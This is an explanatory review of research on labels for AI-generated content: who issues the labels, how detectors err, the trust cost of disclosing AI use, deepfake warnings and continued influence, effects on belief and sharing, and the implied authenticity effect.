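Psychologists usually divide source credibility into expertise, which is how likely the source is to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is how likely it is to tell the truth. A source can have one without the other. For example, the Philippine presidential palace would know whether President Marcos had collapsed at a podium, but it would have a reason to deny it if he had.

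The classic experiment is Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave students articles on four subjects, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students saw an article under a name they respected, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others the same text under a name they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Opinions moved towards the article in a net 23% of cases with the respected sources and 7% with the distrusted ones, although students learned the facts equally well from both. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, probably because students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. A trusted name on an AI label may therefore help most while people can see the label.

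Product warnings sometimes carry the name of someone other than the manufacturer. Since 1970, American cigarette packs have had warnings in the name of the Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesperson on public health. The tobacco company prints the warning, but the name attributes it to a doctor who gains nothing from cigarette sales. Wogalter, Kalsher and Rashid (1999) found that people tended to rate warnings as more credible if they named an expert source such as a federal agency. These ratings don't show that more people would have obeyed the warnings.

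Most AI labels don't identify who issued them. TikTok's "Creator labeled as AI-generated" is an exception, since it identifies the creator as the issuer. "AI info" doesn't show who decided that AI was involved, and many viewers will probably assume it was the platform.

### Who could issue an AI label

| Issuer | What it can know | What might bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | How they made the clip, unless they copied it from someone else | Attention and income, which a label may reduce |
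| Platform | Hidden data in the file, the uploader's declaration, the account's history | Advertising income, good relations with creators, fear of fines |
| Maker of the AI tool | Whether its own tool made the file, if the mark survives | Wanting to look responsible without putting off customers |
| Automatic detector | Statistical signs of AI in the picture or sound | Its developer's choice of training data and wish to sell it |
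| Fact-checker | Often whether the event happened, after hours or days of work | Dependence on funders, though its reputation rests on accuracy |
| State | Official records and what its own staff have seen, but rarely how a clip was made | Public safety, but also its own image |

None of these issuers is clearly both expert and disinterested, and users seem to recognise this. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held online focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States. Participants considered self-disclosure the least reliable method, because a dishonest uploader can leave the label off. Half worried about the power a platform or authority would gain by deciding what to label. Many preferred metadata, which depends on neither the uploader's honesty nor a detector's guess, though some were surprised to learn how easily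 people can remove it.

This suspicion is warranted mainly when a label is missing. An uploader who admits to using AI is usually acting against their own interest, so a label that does appear is probably true. But a government supporter could repost genuine footage of a crackdown with an AI label to discredit it.

Detectors don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they make mistakes. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested one on 100 real images and 100 fully generated ones. It caught 73 of the generated images and wrongly flagged three of the real ones, so 96% of its flags were correct. At the same error rates, in a feed of 1,000 images where only one in ten is AI-made, it would correctly flag 73 of the 100 generated images and wrongly flag 27 of the 900 real ones, so 27% of its labels would be wrong. On a separate set of partly edited pictures, it caught only 35 in 100.

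Viewers could easily mistake the EU's icons for official findings. The European Commission designed the icons but doesn't check the posts that use them, so a viewer who made this mistake would trust the uploader's label as if the Commission had verified it. On a cigarette pack, by contrast, the authority named in the warning endorses the claim.

### Experiments that changed the issuer

The main experiment on who issues a warning is now dated. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) analysed answers that 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter gave in May 2023. Each person saw eight posts, four of them false, and rated how much they trusted each one. A control group saw no warnings. For the other groups, every false post had a warning from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. The warnings were about whether the post was true, not whether AI had made it.

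| Who issued the warning | Fall in trust in false posts, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.14 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.12 |
| Other users | 0.11 |
| Platform | 0.10 |

Having any warning mattered much more than who issued it. After Horne corrected for the number of comparisons, no pairwise difference between issuers remained significant.

The issuer mattered more for some groups. Among people who distrusted news organisations, warnings from the AI tool worked best, and warnings from the platform had no significant effect. Platform warnings also did not significantly change trust among people who distrusted social media companies. This is a bad sign for AI labels, since platforms issue many of them and the people who most distrust platforms may be the hardest to convince.

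The AI tool's small lead may not last. Horne notes that an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues (2020) found fact-checkers the most effective at discouraging sharing and AI the least. Public opinion of AI may also have changed since 2023, and every warning in Horne's experiment was correct, whereas real detectors make mistakes.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, come closer to testing whether the issuer of an AI label matters. In October 2023 they showed 3,223 Americans a misleading AI-made image. A label saying that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the content reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.23 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label that named no issuer reduced it by 0.27. A label can therefore work without naming a trusted issuer, but the rest of the wording also differed, so the experiment can't show how much mentioning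 the fact-checkers helped.

No published experiment seems to have varied only the issuer of an AI label. Researchers could easily do this by showing several groups the same "AI-generated" label and adding "according to the uploader" for one group, "according to TikTok" for another, and so on. Testing this in a family chat would be harder, because participants would also weigh their trust in the issuer against their trust in the relative who sent the clip.

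### What happens when labels are wrong

An issuer's credibility also depends on its record. Many people in the focus groups said they would lose confidence in labels if they saw mistakes, such as Meta's "Made with AI" label on real photographs. Some would tolerate an occasional error, while one participant wanted "like zero error". A few said they would lose trust fastest if an obviously AI-made image had no label.

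That reaction makes sense, because most viewers can detect only obvious mistakes. But it means a platform could lose more trust by failing to label an AI-generated talking cat than a convincing AI-generated flood. People may also be less forgiving of software than of other people. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster who made the same error.

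People may not react to labelling errors the way they say they would. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also surveyed 1,354 people, who each judged whether the claims in 24 posts were true. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and the claims were true in half of each kind. One group saw no labels and a second saw correct labels on all the AI images. For a third group, the researchers mislabelled a third of the images, leaving some AI images unlabelled and putting "AI-Generated" on some real photographs.

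People in the two groups with labels tended to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false. They believed fewer of the claims illustrated with AI images, including the true ones, and more of the false claims illustrated with human-made photographs, most of which had no label. People relied on labels despite the errors. Those in the third group believed claims with AI images more often than those in the second, as one would expect if they were judging by whether each image had a label.

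Most people in the group whose labels had errors couldn't tell that the labels were less reliable. In that group, 72% said that some AI images had no label, but so did 67% of the group whose labels were all correct. In both groups, exactly half of the labelled posts were true, so it was a mistake to use even correct labels to judge whether a claim was true.

The researchers told participants that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated, but not how often the labels were wrong. Anyone who had known the error rate should have relied on the labels less, even when judging whether an image was AI-made. In the third group, the chance that an image was AI-made was one in two overall, two in three if it was labelled and one in three if it wasn't. No published experiment seems to have measured belief in labelled and unlabelled posts after telling participants an error rate, so it isn't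 known whether people would rely on the labels less.

Platforms can also express uncertainty in the label itself. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed 371 people short videos about AI with no label, the label "Content generated by AI", or the label "Suspected AI, please verify". On a seven-point scale, people's intention to avoid such content averaged 3.37 with no label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the hedged one. Only the hedged label differed significantly from no label.

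Gong and colleagues attribute this avoidance to the discomfort of seeing a video that looks real with a label that casts doubt on it. A simpler explanation is that viewers found it easier to scroll on than to do the checking the label called for. The experiment didn't measure belief. Avoiding a doubtful flood video might be a good result, but a platform that earns money from views has a reason to dislike labels that openly state uncertainty.

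### What honest uploaders pay

Uploaders who have nothing to hide may still lose people's trust by disclosing AI use. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person or organisation that discloses it. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if the firms' adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

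Gentler wording didn't remove the penalty, even when the disclosure explained that a human had reviewed the AI's work. It also didn't matter whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The penalty was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology. Most of these examples come from working life, where using AI can look like avoiding work that someone has paid for, so the penalty may be different for people who post videos for fun.

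Research on social media suggests something similar. Carney and colleagues analysed behaviour on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy and ran eight experiments. Disclosures reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less connected to the creator, in part because they thought the creator had made less effort. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, which reports two experiments with Instagram profiles, also found lower engagement, and Sørensen, writing for Copenhagen Business School, adds that it fell most for emotional posts. Gamage and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, so the loss may depend on the kind of post.

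Ober reports that trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the source disclosed it. Long, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found a similar danger in public health messages. Audiences did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages, but finding out later substantially damaged their trust in the source. Disclosing it at the start preserved the institution's credibility.

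An uploader who cares only about trust therefore has to weigh a certain small loss against a possible larger one. Let *c* be the trust lost by disclosing, *k* the trust lost if someone exposes the AI use, and *p* the chance of exposure. Disclosing is the better choice if

c < p × k, or p > c / k

If disclosing AI use reduced the audience's trust by 16% and being exposed reduced it by 30% (an invented figure), disclosing would preserve more trust only if the chance of exposure were above 53%. In Indicator's March 2026 audit, TikTok labelled about a third of AI posts and LinkedIn two-thirds. If viewers treated a platform's label as exposure, hiding AI use would reduce trust by an average of 10% on TikTok and 20% on LinkedIn, so disclosing would be the better choice only on LinkedIn. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) similarly treats disclosure as a strategic choice that depends on how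 audiences will respond and how strictly the platform enforces its rules.

Someone who wants to deceive people has much more to lose by disclosing than an honest uploader does. A label could make a fake evacuation notice useless, so its maker won't add one voluntarily, and can lower the chance of exposure by choosing a tool that leaves no mark. Voluntary labels will therefore appear mostly on honest people's posts, and viewers who trust uploaders less because of a label will mostly be distrusting honest people.

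The penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal, but the University of Arizona says this is unclear. Disclosure rules could also change how people work. In experiments in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, most creators who expected to have to disclose AI use left the image-making to the AI tool. They feared that audiences wouldn't recognise their contribution.

### Crediting AI use

*Unspectacular Feed*, a proposal from November 2026, tries to reward honest creators for disclosing. LeeYouk built a prototype feed in which creators credit their use of AI. When they upload a picture, they choose their technique from a list. They can also explain why they used it, attach the original image and their prompts, and draw around the parts that AI made.

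A detector then checks the picture. The post shows the creator's disclosure, a notice of possible undisclosed AI use, or a notice that no AI was found. Each creator's profile shows what percentage of their posts involved AI and what percentage they disclosed, so a creator can build a reputation for honesty. Viewers can blur the AI-made parts of a picture, and shared copies blur them by default, with the creator's explanation on top.

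LeeYouk tested the feed on 15 creators and 15 viewers in the United States, using pictures related to the conflict with Iran. The creators acted as magazine editors and uploaded three pictures each. Eleven of them thought the effort of disclosing added credibility, but eight said such detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI. Fourteen viewers said a creator's profile influenced their trust in the posts.

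Approving of a disclosure didn't make viewers believe the picture. On a five-point credibility scale, they gave an average of 4.27 to an example without AI, 2.33 to a partly generated one and 1.53 to a fully generated one. LeeYouk suggests this may be the right outcome. A creator who openly credits AI for a picture of an airstrike may deserve more trust, but the picture still isn't evidence that the airstrike happened.

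The credits were often wrong. The creators had received a description of how each picture was made, yet only nine of the 15 described the fully generated airstrike as a simulated scene. Two called it visual enhancement, and one chose "audio cleanup" for this and two other still pictures. If people make such mistakes when trying to be accurate, a detailed credit can look more reliable than it is. LeeYouk also warns that a dishonest creator could gain trust by admitting to a small edit in a fully generated picture.

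The test had no comparison group with ordinary labels, so it can't show whether crediting reduces the trust penalty. The creators also didn't risk losing any real followers. LeeYouk used only AI images that the detector had already caught, so viewers never saw what happens when it misses one. A better test would follow real creators for several months, give half of them credits and half a plain label, and compare how many followers each group lost and how often they failed to disclose AI use. The extra work could put many creators off. Those in the test took a median of 17 minutes to complete the task with three pictures, which a news magazine might accept but someone posting a joke about a flood probably wouldn't.

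## Does a label that is noticed, understood and believed change judgement or behaviour?

A viewer may accept that AI made the flood video and still believe that the street flooded. She may also become angry at the government for neglecting the drains, and send the video to her sister. Researchers therefore measure persuasion, meaning a change of opinion on a wider question, separately from whether people know that AI made the content, believe its claim or would share it. Studies that seem to disagree have often measured different outcomes.

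### Whether AI made the content

Even the modest labels that Gamage and colleagues tested had some effect, and an explicit statement about a text's author can have a much larger one. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans to read a short message in favour of a public policy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the messages. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

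In the more detailed 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues report that 31% of readers without a label thought AI had written the message, compared with 94.6% of those shown the AI label. Of those shown the false label naming a human expert, 89.3% believed it. The messages were the same, so people were relying on the label.

### Whether the claim is true

Results from the largest experiments on belief also support labels. Wittenberg and colleagues followed their October 2023 experiment with a second that December, with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The first experiment used 14 such posts and the second used 29. Labels appeared in a small banner below the image. People said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

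Every label lowered belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. That is a useful effect, but it leaves many people believing the claim.

The first experiment used labels modelled on platforms' existing ones. The second used process labels, which said that the image was "generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered", harm labels, which said that it "could mislead people", and hybrid labels, which combined the two. The table shows differences from the no-label condition, measured in standard deviations. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages, assuming the groups were of roughly equal size.

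| Label | Belief in the claim | Intention to share |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "AI-generated" | −0.14 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| First experiment: average of the three labels that don't mention AI | about −0.23 | about −0.19 |
| Second experiment: AI-generated | about −0.23 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Second experiment: edited or altered | about −0.17 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Second experiment: average of the three labels with "could mislead people" | about −0.28 | about −0.13 |

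In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief about half as much as "Manipulated" did. In the second, it lowered belief about as much as the harm label, which lowered it by about 0.21. A label combining the two lowered belief by 0.34, less than the 0.44 sum of their separate effects, although the difference could be due to chance.

People seem to take a process label, which only describes how an image was made, as a hint about whether the content is true. When Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how far each label helped them tell whether the content was true, the average answer was at least "somewhat", even for process labels. The hint was always right in these experiments because the researchers had chosen only misleading images.

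### When the labelled content isn't misleading

The same hint can do harm on honest content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports a survey of 3,861 British adults. It used a probability sample, drawn at random from the population rather than from people who sign up for online surveys. Everyone read a news-style article about universal basic income, and half also saw an AI icon and a line at the end naming ChatGPT as the author. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale.

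Some respondents first read a short explanation of what generative AI is. The results imply that the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and by only about 0.08 among those who had. Part of the drop may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. Roughly half the respondents had heard little or nothing about it when the survey took place in mid-2024, so the drop could be smaller now.

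In an experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 participants each read eight posts about food and health that ChatGPT had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four posts were true and four were false. Some, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that AI had generated the text. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones.

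A simple measure of how well people tell the two apart is

D = average belief in true posts − average belief in false posts

In the Chinese experiment D fell, so the label made people worse at distinguishing true posts from false ones. If it had only made them equally suspicious of everything, D would not have changed.

The researchers suggest that people associate AI with objectivity, which could make a false claim sound more factual, and that attitudes to AI are unusually favourable in China. The notice may also simply have made people less sure of their own judgement, pulling both sets of ratings towards the middle. Ratings of the false posts had a lot of room to rise, because the researchers had picked posts that people in a pilot test found hard to believe. The result needs repeating with false posts that most people find convincing, and with pictures.

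### Deepfake confessions

Comparing labelled and unlabelled posts shows whether a label reduces belief, but not how much a labelled post still influences people. Measuring that also requires a group that never encountered the claim. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, two of which included such a group.

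The first two experiments had 175 and 275 American participants. Most watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the deepfake version, software had put a different actor's face on the man. Before watching, some people read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

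| Group in the second experiment | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 |

If U is the average rating without a warning, L the rating with one, and C the rating in the control group, the share of the video's influence that the warning removed is

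(U − L) / (U − C) = (2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 63%

The warning removed nearly two-thirds of the video's influence. This is consistent with the findings of Wittenberg and colleagues, whose labels also reduced belief without eliminating it.

In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a two-minute confession by a fictional vegan influencer who had been seen eating a burger. The deepfake version was generated entirely by AI. People who had read the warning still gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 among those who watched the real actor without a warning.

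Psychologists call this continued influence, meaning that information still affects people's judgement after they learn that it is false. Some participants didn't believe the warning. Among those who saw a deepfake with a specific warning, 69%, 82% and 60% in the three experiments thought that the video was fake. But participants who accepted that it was fake still leaned towards judging the person in it guilty, with averages of 0.87, 0.43 and 0.67. About half of them relied on what the person had said in the video.

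People who recognised the fake also cited visual defects more often than the warning. In the third experiment, of the 30 people who thought the video was fake, 24 mentioned something about the video itself and six mentioned the warning. As generators improve and the defects disappear, the same warning might convince fewer people.

These experiments probably overstate how irrational people are. The group that accepted the warning appears to include anyone who answered "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake, and someone who is only fairly sure it was fake can reasonably suspect Carter a little. Carter is also fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to judge, which would give them a reason to use it even if they knew the footage was fake.

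### Filling the gap in a story

A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), included two experiments in Britain with 1,250 people each. Participants read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. Before the clip, some of them saw a warning, alone on the screen for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

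The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, but people who had seen the warning still thought him guiltier than people who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the bad reputation cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with the respected doctor and no warning.

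Spearing and colleagues explain this with a theory that people are uncomfortable with gaps in their understanding of an event and may fill them with whatever is available, including an accusation they know to be unreliable. The briefing describes an injured woman and a white car speeding away, and the video supplies a driver. If viewers discard the video, they no longer know who was driving.

The theory fits the crash better than the bribe, because if Carter is innocent, nothing in the bribe story needs explaining. But if the theory is right, AI labels are poorly suited to preventing continued influence, because they discredit one account of an event without offering another. A report that the police had arrested a different driver should work much better than an "AI-generated" label.

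Studies that use real politicians avoid some of the problems with studies that use fictional ones. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Hameleers and colleagues, which involved more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. One deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, appear to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol. Another made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, appear to attack immigrants.

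Viewers found both videos far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell, most of all among former supporters. A fact-check after the video reduced belief further but didn't restore their opinion of the politicians. That opinion had mostly recovered by the end of the week, however. In the experiments on Carter and Whittaker, participants answered questions about guilt straight after the video, so the results can't show whether its influence would have faded too.

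### Whether the content persuades

Being persuaded to support a policy is different from believing that an event happened. Gallegos and colleagues measured support for four policies before and after people read the messages. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI label made almost no difference, changing support by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasive effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

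Older participants were an exception. The AI label made a message about three points less persuasive to them than the human label did. Excluding everyone who disbelieved the label made little difference to the comparison with unlabelled messages, so disbelief can't explain the null result.

This was a difficult test for a label. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, such as importing medicines and paying college athletes. They told the model to use evidence and expert endorsements, then corrected the factual errors in its text. The label also called the author an "expert" AI model, which is much more favourable than "AI info". Someone who reads an emotional appeal from an apparent flood victim might react more strongly to learning that the victim does not exist.

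The British survey also found no significant change in support for universal basic income, although its label made people less interested in learning about the policy. This null result is weaker evidence because the survey measured support only after people had read the article. If the article hadn't persuaded anyone, the label had no persuasion to undo.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading AI-written article influenced participants' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI, and a disclaimer didn't reduce that influence. Debunking the false content afterwards reduced it, but only debunking combined with a warning beforehand eliminated it.

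### Whether people share it

In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief but didn't significantly change people's intention to share the post. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI did reduce that intention. This is the best evidence that harm labels discourage sharing more than process labels do, but it isn't very strong. In the second experiment, the AI label lowered the intention to share by 0.07 standard deviations and the labels with a harm warning lowered it by about 0.13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI label may also have a small effect that the experiments couldn't detect, since its confidence intervals include reductions as large as 0.15 and 0.18.

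People share posts for many reasons besides believing them. A picture may be funny or beautiful, or relate to something a friend said, and people may still want to share it after learning that AI made it. Sharing a post labelled "AI-generated" probably wouldn't embarrass the sender the way sharing one labelled "False" could. Forgetting the label can't explain the difference between belief and sharing, because participants answered the sharing question first, while the label was fresh in their minds.

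Results on sharing also vary. Altay and Gilardi, cited by Wittenberg and colleagues, found that AI labels on news headlines reduced perceived accuracy and willingness to share, whether the headlines were true or false. People had assumed that AI made up the whole story. All these experiments measured what people said they would do. Carney and colleagues analysed real behaviour on TikTok and found that engagement fell after disclosure, but viewers' reactions to a creator's ordinary posts may be a poor guide to how they treat fake news.

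A label can lose much of its benefit if it reduces belief but not sharing. In an invented example, 1,000 people see a labelled post, and the label cuts the number who believe it from 400 to 320. If 50 people still share the post, each with 20 others who see no label, it reaches another 1,000 people, and perhaps 400 of them believe it. The label has prevented 80 false beliefs, all in the first audience. If it had also halved sharing, it would have prevented another 200.

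### Why the results differ

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of researchers, combined many of these experiments in a 2026 meta-analysis. It covers 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, and is summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Labels modestly reduced the perceived credibility of AI-generated misinformation on average, but their effects varied so widely that IPIE advises against relying on labels alone. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with IPIE, add in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026) that a badly designed label can have no effect or even backfire.

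This is better evidence than any single experiment provides that labels usually push belief in the intended direction, but it is weaker evidence about their overall value. The 60 effects include the influence of misinformation itself and other remedies, so only some of them concern labels. The summary reports credibility, not persuasion or sharing, and an analysis of misinformation can't show how much credibility true posts lose. Most of the experiments also took place in the United States and Western Europe, usually in controlled conditions.

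Much of the variation in labels' effects probably comes from the kind of content. A picture of a ruined airport serves mainly as evidence that the airport is in ruins, so learning that AI made the picture removes the main reason to believe that. A written argument gives reasons, and these are no weaker because a machine wrote them. That would explain why labels lowered belief in the pictures Wittenberg and colleagues tested but didn't make Gallegos and colleagues' messages less persuasive.

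IPIE also found that people have become more sceptical of AI-made pictures and video over time, and less sceptical of AI-written text. A label on a picture may therefore add less today than it did in 2023, because more viewers already suspect the picture. A label on text now gives readers more new information, but the experiments so far give little reason to expect that it will make the text less persuasive.

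Wording and prominence differ just as much. Spearing and colleagues told people that the content was probably false and made them look at the warning for five seconds. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner, and some participants said they hadn't noticed it at first. The confession experiments therefore tested warnings under fairly favourable conditions. If a prominent deepfake warning leaves a third of a video's influence in place, "AI info" in grey text above a post will probably leave more.

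A label's effect can also depend on the subject of the picture. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* found that labels had limited impact overall on AI-made pictures about climate change and immigration. For the immigration pictures, community notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. An average across subjects would hide this difference, and a platform that tested its label on only one subject could choose the wrong design for another.

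### What a label ought to change

Some of these null results aren't failures, because AI can illustrate a true claim as easily as a false one. A viewer who learns that AI made a picture should simply return to what she believed before she saw it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

odds of a flood after seeing the video = odds before × P(video, if there was a flood) / P(video, if there wasn't)

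Genuine footage of a flooded street is far more likely to exist if the street flooded, so the fraction is large and the odds that it flooded rise sharply. But anyone can generate such a video with AI in any weather, so for an AI-generated video the fraction is close to 1 and the odds should hardly change.

How far belief should fall therefore depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with. The probabilities below are invented.

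| Claim | Before the video | After the video, without a label | After the video, with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street in Kingston flooded during the hurricane | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Sharks swam in a hotel pool | 2% | 40% | 2% |

On these figures, the label would have worked perfectly if a survey found that 70% of people who saw the labelled flood video still believed the street had flooded, though a journalist might report that it had failed. If only 20% had believed it, the label would have misled people about a street that had probably flooded, and some of them might have tried to drive down it.

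The right comparison is therefore with people who never saw the post, but Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments had no such group. By that standard, the deepfakes of Carter and Whittaker kept some influence they shouldn't have had, though the doubts about fictional stories still apply.

Readers of the policy messages were mostly reasonable to be persuaded despite the label, since an argument for paying college athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. But readers usually take the facts in an argument on trust, and AI models sometimes invent facts. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the errors in their messages, so ignoring the label did their readers little harm. Someone who reads an unchecked message in a family chat has more reason to discount it because of the label.

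## What do labels make people think of unlabelled content?

Labels also affect how people see unlabelled posts. Someone who scrolls past three clips marked "AI-generated" and then sees an unmarked flood video may assume that it is real footage. That assumption is safer if the platform labels most synthetic clips, but she probably doesn't know how many it labels.

### The implied truth effect

Researchers first found this kind of inference with fact-checkers' warnings. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, point out that a headline without a warning is ambiguous, because fact-checkers may have found it true or may never have checked it.

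In their model, a reader has some prior belief that a headline is true and some idea of how often fact-checkers check headlines and make mistakes. If she follows Bayes' rule, a warning lowers her belief and the absence of a warning raises it. David Rand, one of the researchers, called the inference "perfectly rational" in an MIT News article.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. Everyone else saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election, on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered perceived accuracy by 0.032, while untagged headlines, true or false, gained 0.011.

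In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was much more obvious this time, with the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture in red. When no headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, this fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones.

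Warnings can therefore do more harm than good if they cover too few false headlines. Suppose a warning lowers belief in a false headline by *w*, and seeing no warning raises it by *g*. If *c* is the share of false headlines with a warning, average belief in them falls only if

c × w > (1 − c) × g, or c > g / (w + g)

This threshold is about 26% based on the first experiment's figures and about 32% based on those from the second, which measured sharing. Pennycook and colleagues give a similar figure, one-third, but note that the boost to untagged headlines may be smaller if people believe that fact-checkers miss most of them.

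Warnings also take time to appear. According to a leaked email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook took more than three days in 2017 to tag a story after fact-checkers disputed it. Until then, the story benefited from having no tag. A platform can add an AI label immediately if it reads the file's metadata, but a label that depends on a user's report will have the same problem.

### The same effect with AI labels

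First Draft, an organisation that worked on misinformation, asked in *There are lots of ways to label AI content* whether labels on AI content would have an "implied un-manipulated effect". Researchers now call this the implied authenticity effect, in which unlabelled content seems more authentic because other content has a label.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for this effect in April 2025 on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six had genuine news photographs, and six had images that people had made or altered with AI and shared as real, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

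A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, chosen at random, and a third group saw "Misleading" on three of them. Both labels came with a note that the post contained AI-generated media, and the third group's note added that it might be misleading. After each post, participants rated whether the event in the picture had happened.

| Type of image | Change in perceived authenticity, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
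|---|---|
| AI image labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI image labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled images | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled genuine photographs | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images | +0.011 (not significant) |

The two labels worked equally well, lowering the perceived authenticity of labelled images by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much, 0.057 standard deviations (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100).

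The genuine photographs all showed real events, so people were right to trust them more. Extra trust in the unlabelled AI images would be harmful, but the experiment was too small to show whether there was any. If belief in those images rose by 0.019, labels would reduce average belief in AI images only if they covered more than about 17% of them. If it rose by 0.011, the threshold would be about 11%. Instagram labelled 14% in Indicator's March 2026 audit, which is between the two thresholds. But half the AI images in the experiment had labels, and people who rarely see a label may read less into its absence.

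The participants were also unusually young and skilled. Their average age was 31, only four were 65 or older, and they rated their internet skills at 4.3 out of 5. Older users might react differently.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two, with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled synthetic images. They attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. Labels on some images implied that the others were authentic, but also made people more suspicious in general. The implied authenticity effect is probably real but small, and it may disappear among people whom the labels have made wary of everything.

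### Real photographs with false captions

A genuine photograph can illustrate a false claim, and an AI label on it would be wrong. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included such posts in their survey, for example a real photograph with the false claim that someone had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl. They also included true claims with AI images, such as news that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series.

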